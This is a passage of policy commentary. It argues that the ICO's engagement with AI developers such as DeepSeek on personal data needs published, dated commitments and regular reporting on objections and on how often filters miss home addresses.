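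On balance, engagement was a sensible first step, particularly with a company like DeepSeek that the ICO might struggle to punish, but it is much less convincing as the last one because developers can easily forget a promise with no public deadline. The ICO could fix part of this without new powers by asking each developer to agree to a published list of its commitments, with dates, and then reporting which ones the developer has kept. X already sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Each AI developer could similarly report how many objections it received, how many it upheld, and how many home addresses its filter missed in the latest test.
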